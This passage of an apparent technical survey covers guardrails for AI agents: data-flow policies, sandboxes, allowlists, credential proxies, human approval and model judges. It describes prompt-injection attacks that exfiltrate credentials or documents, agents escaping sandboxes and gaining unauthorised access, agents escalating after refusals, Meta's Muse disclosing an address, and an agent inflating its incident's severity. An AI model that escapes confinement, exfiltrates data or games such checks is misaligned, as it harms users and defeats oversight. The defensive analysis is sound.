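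*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as nearly eliminating AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later runs confirm the security but not the task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Nikolaou and colleagues, who were extending CaMeL and had less reason to make it look bad, recorded 49 of 97 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 48 failures, 22 occurred because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and most of the rest were policy refusals. Better planning models should reduce the planning failures but not the refusals.

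### Tracing an action back through its history

A company can avoid rebuilding its agent around variables or fixed plans by adding a monitor that records how events depend on one another. PCAS, an early 2026 system, combines such a record with rules written in a language derived from the database query language Datalog. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

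Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which has the same basic design. FORGE links each message, tool call and result to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, the monitor follows those links backwards and applies rules such as this one:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
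```

The rule blocks only actions that send something outside the company and depend on both untrusted input and secret data. In one test, an outside document contained instructions to send secret merger plans to an attacker. An agent with only a written warning against leaks sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none, and it still delivered a harmless internal report every time.

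Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo. FIDES's rule blocks important actions once untrusted text has entered the prompt, while the other policy checks whether the user requested each action and where its target came from. Without either policy, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. FIDES's rule reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but it also reduced task completion to 33.2%. With the per-action policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. The comparison didn't test FIDES as a whole, because it used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, but it suggests that much of the drop in task completion under data-flow rules comes from applying one label to everything the model has read.

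### Nothing before login

Hong and colleagues' example of an ordering rule is "Block all other tools until authenticate_user completes successfully". Engineers can write this in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what must hold at each point in a sequence:

$$(\neg\,\mathit{other})\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{auth}$$

Here *other* means that the agent calls any tool except the login tool, and *auth* means that a login has succeeded. The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf{W}$ means "until, if ever". If no login ever succeeds, the other tools stay blocked.

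To enforce the rule, the monitor needs to remember only whether a login has succeeded:

| Monitor's state | Proposed call | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Login tool | Runs it, and switches to "unlocked" if the tool reports success |
| Locked | Any other tool | Refuses it and stays locked |
| Unlocked | Any tool | Runs it, unless another rule forbids it |

If an agent tries to look up an order before the customer has logged in, the monitor blocks the lookup. A login attempt with the wrong password leaves the monitor locked, while a correct login allows the lookup. The agent can't change the monitor's state by claiming that the customer has logged in.

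A rule that only requires customers to log in before asking about an order would let one customer ask about another's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can also depend on facts it looks up. Its version of the rule requires that the customer was successfully identified earlier and owns the order. Agent-C keeps a list of past calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C checks whether adding it to the list would break any rule, and if so, has the model generate a different call.

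On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised rule compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task completion rose by about four percentage points for each model. Agent-C's design guarantees full compliance, as did the design of Hong and colleagues' checks, but it does not guarantee higher completion. With open models, compliance averaged 38% without guardrails, 74% with DynaGuard (which relies on a second model) and 82% with AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, so the developers of a rival system might have got better results with it.

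Some ordering rules require a later action, such as closing every security ticket the agent opens. A monitor can block a premature call, but it can't make the agent take a later step. *MENTOR* (2026) therefore refuses the agent's request to finish until the task is complete. When it blocks a premature call, it names the step that must come first, which is better advice for a stuck agent than Progent's general suggestion to try other tools.

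CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path a plan could take for rule violations before anything runs. In a simulated security team, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL's checks could not express.

### Which guarantees hold without an attacker

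The designers of these systems were mostly concerned with prompt injection, and AgentDojo's attack figures don't measure how often an agent exceeds its scope on its own. But some of these rules don't depend on detecting planted instructions.

The confidentiality rule is one of them. It blocks an agent from sending the salary file to Lena, whether an attacker planted the idea or the agent thought it would be helpful. It would also have stopped the agent that posted its user's code on a programming forum, provided the code was labelled and the posting tool checked the label. But the rule covers only disclosure, so it would not have stopped an agent from deleting emails or cancelling a stranger's booking. It also doesn't restrict what an agent reads on behalf of a user who has access, so Ruth's agent could still go through her bank statements to plan a holiday.

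FORGE's three-part rule gives weaker protection when the agent has read only internal files. Nothing is tainted in that case, so the rule lets the agent email secrets to an outsider. Removing the condition about untrusted input would close that gap but would also block more legitimate messages.

Integrity rules lose most of their effect when the agent itself misjudges what its user wants. Costa and colleagues argue that when an agent discloses something after reading only trusted data, one can assume the disclosure was intentional. That is sensible if the only worry is an outsider taking control, but it doesn't hold for an agent that makes its own mistakes about the user's wishes. Their own tests contain a mild example. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the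 payment's description. No rule blocked the change, because the agent had read only trusted fields.

These rules can still help by accident. *Sapien* describes a web-browsing agent that emailed a site's owner after a failed search. The agent took the address from an untrusted page, so a policy that allows only trusted recipients would have stopped the email.

In many of the incidents described earlier, agents started with ordinary requests and escalated when these failed. CaMeL's fixed plan limits this escalation, because an agent that has to follow a program written in advance can't respond to a refusal by searching for passwords unless the program already includes that step. The protection disappears if developers let the model write a new plan after every failure. It also doesn't stop a plan that broke the rules from the start. When a prompt told the agent that time was short and that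 it should disconnect a computer without the required approval, the model wrote a plan that did so. CaMeL's checks allowed the plan, but CaMeLoT, which had a rule requiring approval, rejected it.

Ordering rules hold equally well with or without an attacker, and there is some direct evidence for this. Palumbo and colleagues tested a team of agents that researched drug side effects, with no attacker present. The agents had to get a supervisor's approval before consulting a US government database of drug labels. In 15 trials without a monitor to enforce this rule, they consulted the database 40 times without approval. With the monitor, they never did. They reached the right answer in all 15 trials either way, but the monitor raised average running time from 59 to 67 seconds because agents had to go back for approval and try again. However, these agents could easily get approval, and agents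 with an impossible task might respond differently to a refusal.

These rules depend on the monitor having a record of every relevant flow. A single shell command can read a file and send it to a website, and a monitor that receives only the command cannot check the read and the send separately. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE does not cover network connections that an agent's code opens directly. Similarly, labeling a password in a configuration file helps only if the software that performs the login checks the label. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping credentials for live systems out of the agent's reach.

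## Limits on network, credentials and approvals

Checks on individual calls are hard to write for an agent with a shell or a web browser, because nobody can list its possible actions in advance. Operators can instead restrict the files, network addresses and credentials available to the agent. They can also make the harness hold certain steps until a person approves them.

### What a sandbox blocks

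Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Suppose an agent is repairing an online shop's software, which is all in one folder. Its *allowlist*, the list of network addresses it may contact, contains only a registry of software packages. The sandbox would handle its commands like this:

| What the command tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit a file in the shop's folder | The edit succeeds |
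| Edit the user's login settings, which are outside the folder | The operating system refuses |
| Download a package from the registry | The proxy passes the request on |
| Send a file to an unlisted website | The proxy holds the request and asks the user |

The proxy, a program outside the sandbox, relays network requests. The sandbox's file and network limits also apply to every program a command starts, so they work even if the command's text doesn't reveal its effects. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the two limits depend on each other. An agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that could change any file could easily break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

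By default, this sandbox restricts writing much more than reading, so the network limit is the main protection for secrets on the machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt included ordinary setup steps, but also told the agent to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the instruction came from the user. A network limit would have blocked the transfer whatever the reason for it, so it works equally well against an agent that sends out a credential on its own initiative.

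A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file tools or connectors to other services, which run directly on the user's machine. Codex has a similar gap. Users can close it by running the whole program in an isolated environment.

The isolation software must also withstand the agent's attempts to escape. A container shares the core of its operating system with the machine it runs on, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a specialist in the technology, therefore concludes that containers can't be relied on to confine programs. Anthropic reports that its own models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

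A *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is a stronger barrier. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Code that the agent runs there can access only the folders the user has chosen. Cowork can make a folder read-only for the agent, or let it edit files but not delete them, though an agent could presumably still ruin a file by overwriting it. The virtual machine also keeps out the security software that companies install on employees' computers, so administrators have to rely on event logs exported afterwards.

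Anthropic found that the standard isolation components held up, but the code it had written around them failed. In three cases reported by outsiders, a downloaded project could run its own code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. Another failure involved Cowork's allowlist.

### Every permitted service becomes part of the boundary

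An allowlist restricts which destinations an agent can contact, but not what it can do there. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included them. An outsider showed that a file containing planted instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the documents through because the address was on the list. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that address.

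Some services also contact other addresses on request. Let $A$ be the set of services on the allowlist, and let $N(s)$ be the set of addresses that service $s$ will contact for its users. The agent can then reach at least

$$A \cup \bigcup_{s \in A} N(s).$$

An agent using a package proxy that can fetch only from two named registries can reach just those two additional addresses. If the proxy has an open internet connection and a flaw lets users choose what it fetches, the agent can reach the whole internet through it, as happened with OpenAI's Artifactory. The link-checking service urlquery.net fetches pages for anyone by design, so an allowlist that includes it blocks very little.

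A package proxy therefore needs limits of its own. A firewall can restrict its outgoing connections to the registries it needs, which contains the damage even from an undiscovered flaw. The agents' credentials should let them download packages but not store files. If agents aren't supposed to communicate, they also need separate copies of the proxy, or at least must not be able to write to shared storage. OpenAI's setup in July had none of these limits.

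Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, which passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to that session. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an agent that gained full control of its virtual machine, as some did at OpenAI, could probably interfere with the proxy.

Even a well-secured service can carry information out. Anthropic warns that any outgoing connection can leak data the agent can read, and the queries that agents left in Vanderbilt's visitor log show that a query can be enough. Agents that browse the open web are the hardest to restrict, because a short allowlist would defeat their purpose. For these agents, it matters more which files they can read and which accounts their browsers are signed in to.

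### Credentials the agent can use but not read

An agent can use a credential without holding it. The web version of Claude Code runs each session in a sandbox on a remote server. To upload code to GitHub, the agent signs in to a proxy with a credential that works only with that proxy. The proxy checks the credential and makes sure the upload is going to the right repository and branch, the separate line of changes assigned to the session. It then adds the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request. Anthropic keeps the real token outside the sandbox, so an agent that searches the sandbox for passwords won't find it.

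Hiding the token would achieve little without the check on the destination, because if the proxy added the token to every request, the agent could do anything the user's GitHub account allowed. Even with the check, the agent can damage its own branch.

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a more limited token for each session. Revoking that token leaves the user's login intact. Short expiry times also limit how long a leaked credential works, but an agent may act before it expires. OpenAI's agents needed less than a day to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, so credentials that expired daily might not have stopped them.

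Separating development from production, the live systems that customers use, protects against both deliberate overreach and accidents like the one in the rebuilt Replit incident. The separation has to include credentials, because an agent on a development machine that stores a production password can still reach production. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, recommends giving each agent its own account with the minimum access it needs, granted only for the task.

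Many organisations would struggle to do this because, as Kanchi argues, assignments change much faster than permissions. Some jobs also need broad access. An incident coordinator may have to act on any incident in the queue, even if today's rota assigns her only one. Incentives probably make the problem worse, because people complain as soon as a missing permission stops their work, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody uses it.

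Kanchi cites Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. Its developers used an agent to sort incoming problem reports, which doesn't require publishing anything. But the agent shared credentials with the system that released new versions, and a prompt injection attack on the agent led to the publication of an unauthorised package. A separate account for the agent would have prevented the publication, even with a successful injection.

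Anthropic's GitHub proxy shows that software can issue narrow permissions automatically when the resource a task needs, such as a single branch, is known in advance. This is harder when finding the right resource is part of the task. An agent diagnosing a fault in a live service may not know which of twenty systems it will need to change. The operator can give the agent read-only access to all twenty and require a person's approval before it changes any of them.

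### Approval by a person

The harness, not the model, has to enforce an approval, as with the airline's confirmation button. It should hold the call, show the person exactly what will happen, and run only that call once they approve.

Approval also depends on the person reading the request. Claude Code originally asked before nearly every command or change, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic says that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. The 93% figure alone doesn't show this, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But attention would plausibly fade when dangerous requests are rare. If a developer sees 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about once every ten working days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

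In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, because commands that stayed within its limits no longer needed approval. The developer in the example would see 16 requests a day instead of 100. She would probably read them more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how many mistakes were caught.

Experienced users of Claude Code let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This can be a sensible way to supervise a long programming task, where most mistakes can be undone, but it works less well for actions that take effect in seconds. For example, Summer Yue saw OpenClaw start deleting her emails but couldn't stop it from her phone.

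The person approving a request must also understand it. Anthropic expects programmers to be able to judge a shell command, but not the office workers who use Cowork, so it gave Cowork fixed limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can let a command run outside it too, so a tired user can approve an exception. Cowork's original design had no component that could grant one. Anthropic later moved the part of Cowork that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine, because a failure at startup had made the whole product unusable, but the code the agent runs is still confined to the virtual machine.

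If the other limits are in place, an operator can require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse. Cragg lists deletions, payments, changes to access rights and messages to people outside the organisation. Permission to read private data arguably belongs on the list too. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that a user who connects a credit card can later withdraw access, but the agent will already have read the card's past transactions.

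### The keyboard sale

A *standing permission* reduces approval fatigue by letting one decision cover many later actions, including some the user may not have imagined. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Muse accepted an offer on a used keyboard listed at CA$15, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup, all without telling him.

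NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to him in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened.

Robb first said he had not approved any of this. After going through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had let him allow messages to buyers once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the permission covered template messages that included the pickup address he had entered. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules but, by Robb's account,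 promised to explain the permission more clearly.

Meta had built a safeguard for actions like these. Sentinel, a program separate from the agent, inspects everything that leaves Muse's virtual machine. According to SiliconANGLE, it first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action. If there is none, the user has to approve it, and a Meta executive quoted by Fast Feed said these requests go directly to the user without passing through the model. This is a sound design for enforcing approvals, but Robb's "Allow Always" probably counted as an existing policy, in which case Sentinel would not have asked for his approval.

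The permission covered a whole channel, so it applied equally to a message confirming that a keyboard was still available and to one agreeing to a sale and revealing where the seller lives. Clearer wording would have helped Robb understand the risk, but he would still have had to approve every message or none. Meta could instead create a separate tool for accepting offers, with its own approval, and have the harness insert the address only after the seller confirms a pickup. Muse could then answer routine questions without being able to send the address.

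Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test whether it would. It gave the address to five more people, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Like any rule in a prompt, his instruction could fail to change what the agent did, and apparently no software change had been made to enforce it. For another item, Muse suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged. Code can easily enforce a minimum price if the agent has to enter its offer in a separate field, but not if it can name a price in the text of a message.

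### What developers changed

After the July attack, OpenAI said it was adding stronger isolation, limits on internet access, tighter control over access to its models, and more monitoring, according to Mint. It announced similar changes for research evaluations after the Medicare case. These measures address weaknesses that its agents had used, but OpenAI has published no test showing that the new barriers hold. A test would be useful because agents got past the first repair of Artifactory in less than two days. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August (Nolan, 2026). It announced another pause in September, and it is unclear whether that one has ended.

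Anthropic announced its changes on August 31. It acknowledged that its tests had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the software blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation.

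Evidence supports some of these measures. In September, Anthropic reported that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier incidents, though it gave no detection rate. It had built the monitors with those incidents in mind, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar kinds of escape. A review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, though none of these had compromised an outside system. Anthropic was still fixing the mistakes at the end of August.

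Anthropic also asked outside organisations to follow new rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Most of the rules correspond to something that went wrong earlier in the year:

- The test environment should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the access keys for that connection should stay outside.
- Testers should check the configuration before each evaluation, then have the model try to escape under close supervision and report if it succeeds.
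- They should confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt should state what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor that knows the scope should watch each run and end it if the model goes outside.

These commitments will help only if testers keep them. A configuration check would have exposed the open connection behind Anthropic's own incidents.

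Detection was also slow. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that there was no indication the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident, disclosed later, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic says it monitored some risky tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

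Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under the new rules. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By August 31, most of that training had restarted, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated classifier. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work as part of the response, but Anthropic says the transfer was part of a programme that began in April, and that most teams had met their targets by early summer. The programme also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and made the company's computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

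Meta designed its limits on Muse before the keyboard sale. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta announced the agent on September 8 with a dedicated virtual machine for each user. According to PPC Land, this machine also stores the credentials for connected services and runs Sentinel, which is kept separate from the agent. Mathrubhumi reports that the agent uses substitute tokens instead of real passwords and card details. Meta's detailed description of the design includes no measurements of how often Sentinel stops harmful actions or lets them through.

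Two reports from outside Meta raise doubts about Muse's protections. A security researcher reportedly manipulated Muse into sending voice recordings and other data to an outside server, according to Channel 24's *Meta Muse отримала доступ до приватних повідомлень без дозволу користувача*. The journalist Jason Aten also said that Muse had read his private messages on a Mac without permission. Meta replied that this was technically impossible unless he had enabled two settings, and that its protections would hold even if the app had a bug. The dispute remains unresolved, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. Muse had told Aten that it was reading his notifications, but Meta called that explanation inaccurate, so the dispute can't be settled by relying on what Muse said.

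On October 2, Apple said it would add controls to the Mac's operating system because users did not fully understand the access that agents were gaining to mail, messages and browsing history. Operating-system controls could limit an agent even if its developer's permission system failed.

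## How well each kind of enforcement holds, and what it misses

Developers mostly test a guardrail against the dangers they had in mind when they built it. The ROGUE-AI project compared several kinds of guardrail under harder conditions. Wang and colleagues added the guardrails to their rebuilt incidents, then rewrote some of the incidents to target the guardrails' weak points.

### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

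The researchers ran 62 of the 108 rebuilds with one to three defences taken from the incident report or the vendor's fix. They sorted the defences into four kinds. "Instructions or labels" are mostly text for the agent's model, such as a rule in the system prompt or marks around untrusted text, but this group also includes a second model that monitors actions. Tool-layer checks include lists of allowed or forbidden actions, restricted credentials and spending caps. Approval requires a simulated user to confirm a step. Data-flow tracking traces where data came from, sometimes in combination with other defences.

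For 25 of the defended rebuilds, the researchers wrote an adapted variant in which whoever is behind the harm knows how the defence works. The table shows how many of the finished sessions involved harm.

| Defence and test | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels, standard | 0/39 | 3/42 | 2/39 | 11/39 | 10/39 |
| Instructions or labels, adapted | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
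| Tool-layer checks, standard | 3/144 | 6/154 | 7/144 | 5/144 | 5/144 |
| Tool-layer checks, adapted | 7/69 | 17/76 | 22/69 | 22/69 | 30/69 |
| Approval, standard | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 |
| Data-flow tracking, standard | 0/27 | 0/33 | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 |
| Data-flow tracking, adapted | 0/12 | 0/14 | 0/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |

Across the five models, harm occurred despite tool-layer checks in 4% of sessions in the standard tests and 28% in the adapted ones. With data-flow tracking, the rates were 0% and 5%. The adapted tests covered only some of the rebuilds, so the choice of incidents may explain part of the rise. But with tool-layer checks, harm rose for every model, and by a lot for most.

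Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each check examines. The tool-layer checks that failed matched the form of an action, such as a name or a location, and the adapted variant offered the same action in another form. Data-flow tracking depends on where the data came from, which stays the same when the form changes. Restricted credentials and spending caps also limit what an action can do, whatever its form, since a cap applies however the agent spends the money. The published totals group these credentials and caps with the lists, so the 28% probably understates how well the credentials and caps hold.

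One rebuild compares the two approaches using a tool that changed after the user had approved it. When the approval was tied to the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When it was tied to a hash of the tool's description (a short code that changes if the text does) and the software checked the hash at every call, harm followed in none of 16 sessions.

The adapted results are probably the better guide for an agent that responds to a refusal by trying one form of the action after another. When the firewall blocked agents on the Australian health institute's main site, for example, they turned to its unprotected test server.

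Approval had a perfect record, but under easy conditions. The simulated user read every request, never got tired and approved only actions that the task had asked for. Approval was also not tested against an adapted variant. This kind of approval helps only when the harmful step goes beyond the task. In the iCloud rebuild, copying the files and deleting the originals looked like ordinary work, so a user would probably have approved the deletion.

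Approval can also keep an agent from finishing. GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task in 7 of 27 sessions with approval (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without any defence (40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the confirmation or that the user declined a step the task needed. With so few sessions, the drop could be due to chance. The other four models completed a larger share of sessions with approval (63% to 81%) than without a defence (51% to 66%). GPT-5.6-luna completed 18 of 27 sessions with data-flow tracking (67%) and 57 of 120 with tool-layer checks (48%). Each defence ran on a different set of rebuilds, so these figures can't isolate a defence's effect on task completion.

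### What a judging model sees

The ROGUE-AI table gives little information about neural guardrails because it puts the monitoring model and prompt rules in the same row. With these guardrails, the harness usually sends the judging model the proposed call, the rule and some context before the call runs, then acts on the model's verdict.

Designers have to choose what context a judge sees. The classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while the judge in Kanchi's experiment receives only who is calling, what the call is and who owns which resources. More context can help a judge, but it can also pass on the agent's mistakes. For example, Anthropic's monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted its conclusion that nothing real was at stake.

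A judge can miss violations, and it can also block legitimate calls. When violations are rare, even a low rate of wrongful blocks causes a lot of interruptions. If one call in 1,000 is out of scope and a judge wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block about ten legitimate calls for every out-of-scope call the agent makes.

Results also depend on what the designers told the judge to look for. In ROGUE-AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions but caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker.

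### How reliably models apply written policies

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply a policy they have just read. They used 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot and wrote three policies for each. The model had to list every rule that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

At the easiest level, each rule applies on its own. The middle level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The hardest level uses the same kind of policy but with an invented vocabulary, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The table shows how often three models produced exactly the right list.

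| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 38.6% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
| Same structure, invented terms | 33.0 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

These figures understate how well the models judge a single rule, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If mistakes are independent, a model that judges each rule correctly with probability $a$ gets all $n$ rules right with probability $a^n$. GPT-5.5's 54.0% on about 16 rules corresponds to $a \approx 0.96$, and so does its 35.3% on about 29 rules. On this rough estimate, the greater number of rules is enough to explain the drop between the first two levels. With invented terms, $a$ falls to about 0.94. That is respectable for judging free text but far less reliable than a database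 lookup, and an operator with a long policy would often see mistakes.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to apply policies its users supply, did much better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and gave the relevant context for that rule. Its exact matches rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. Operators tend to prefer small judges because they are cheap, and these results suggest giving such a judge short, separate questions, though each question requires another model call.

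At the easiest level, the models often reacted to keywords without checking who had said something or whether the speaker had denied it. At the middle level, they applied exceptions whose conditions had not been met, which in a guardrail could let a forbidden action through. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer in 7.9% of cases, and its score excludes those cases. A harness needs a default for such refusals, and blocking the call is safer than allowing it.

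SafePyramid tests chatbot conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about tool calls. Language models wrote the conversations, the policies and the answer key. Human experts agreed with the key more than 90% of the time on a sample, so some of the tested models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

### A model for the facts and logic for the rule

A judge has to work out what happened and then how the rules apply to it. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps by having a language model estimate the facts and ordinary software apply the rules to them.

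PL-Guard checks a chatbot's draft reply. For each of 16 statements, such as "the response refuses the request", it asks a model to answer True or False. It doesn't use the answer itself, but the probabilities $q_T$ and $q_F$ that the model assigns to the two words:

$$p = \frac{q_T}{q_T + q_F}.$$

It passes these values to ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules about uncertain facts. One rule labels a reply a needless refusal if it refuses a harmless request. In one example, the chatbot refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, probably because of the words "blow up". The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. ProbLog treats the two as independent and multiplies them to get about 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system told the chatbot to answer.

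Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard with simpler methods on 450 test requests:

| Method | Harmful help given, 200 unsafe requests | Needless refusals, 250 safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help once, compared with 12 times for the judge, but it refused 36 harmless requests, while the judge refused 13. Which is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. The comparison doesn't show that the logic caused the difference, because a judge with stricter instructions might also have given less harmful help and refused more harmless requests. PL-Guard took 30 seconds per request, and the judge took 33.

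Its clearer advantage is that people can find out why it failed. One test request asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model estimated only a 6% probability that the request was harmful, so ProbLog calculated almost no risk and the guardrail let the chatbot's answer through. The rules worked correctly, but the model's estimate was wrong. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding statements about third-party records and whether the user has authorisation. They concede that the answer, which sent the user to the proper government office, was arguably safe.

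PL-Guard could not serve as a reference monitor in its present form because it only recommends an action to the chatbot's model, which may not follow it. In an agent, the harness could refuse a tool call directly, but the verdict would still depend on estimated facts. An operator should therefore use estimates only for questions that no database can answer, such as whether a customer "explicitly" asked for compensation, and look up the other facts.

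### A code monitor and a model judge at the same boundary

Kanchi tested a code check and a model judge on the same task, the security queue in which both agents have ample time to finish, so any missed deadline is avoidable. Each agent must resolve its own incident before a deadline. To do so, it needs a shared slot, which goes to the incident with the highest severity rating.

The code monitor looks up who owns the resource named in a call and refuses the call if the owner isn't the caller. The judge, a smaller model than the agents, decides whether to allow the call based on the caller, the call and the list of assignments. Three models ran 40 episodes each with no defence, with the monitor and with the judge.

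Both defences stopped every crossing. The monitor was certain to do so, because it refuses exactly what the experiment counts as a crossing. The judge could have missed some but didn't, and it wrongly blocked nothing under the definition Kanchi had fixed beforehand. Without a defence, the other agent missed its deadline in 15 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek V3.2. It missed its deadline in no episodes with the monitor and in one with the judge.

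Enforcement also helped the agents get more done. With the monitor, both agents finished in all 40 episodes for every model. Without it, both finished in only 16 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek.

The judge did far better here than expected from SafePyramid's results, probably because it had one short rule and a tidy list of owners. Code also works best under those conditions. The monitor gave the same protection without any model calls or delay, while the judge added 10 to 30 calls per episode, each taking about 0.8 seconds. Those calls cost roughly a cent per episode or less.

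The main reason to use a judge is to handle cases that a simple rule gets wrong, but this judge relied mostly on names. In a small demonstration, it blocked a call that would have helped the other agent, only because the call named that agent's incident. Kanchi tested only one judge with one prompt, and no agent tried to shape its calls to get past it. A test with disputed or changing assignments would be more informative, since code can't easily track those.

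### Harm from an action within scope

The deadline missed under the judge had a different cause. An agent rated its own incident as more severe than it was, which moved the incident ahead in the queue and took the other agent's slot. Kanchi counted five such false ratings in the defended episodes. The other four caused no missed deadlines, because there was usually still time to finish.

Rating its own incident is part of the agent's assignment, so the action is in scope, and neither defence checked for any other problem with it. The monitor checked only whose incident the call concerned. The judge saw that the call named only the caller's own incident and allowed it.

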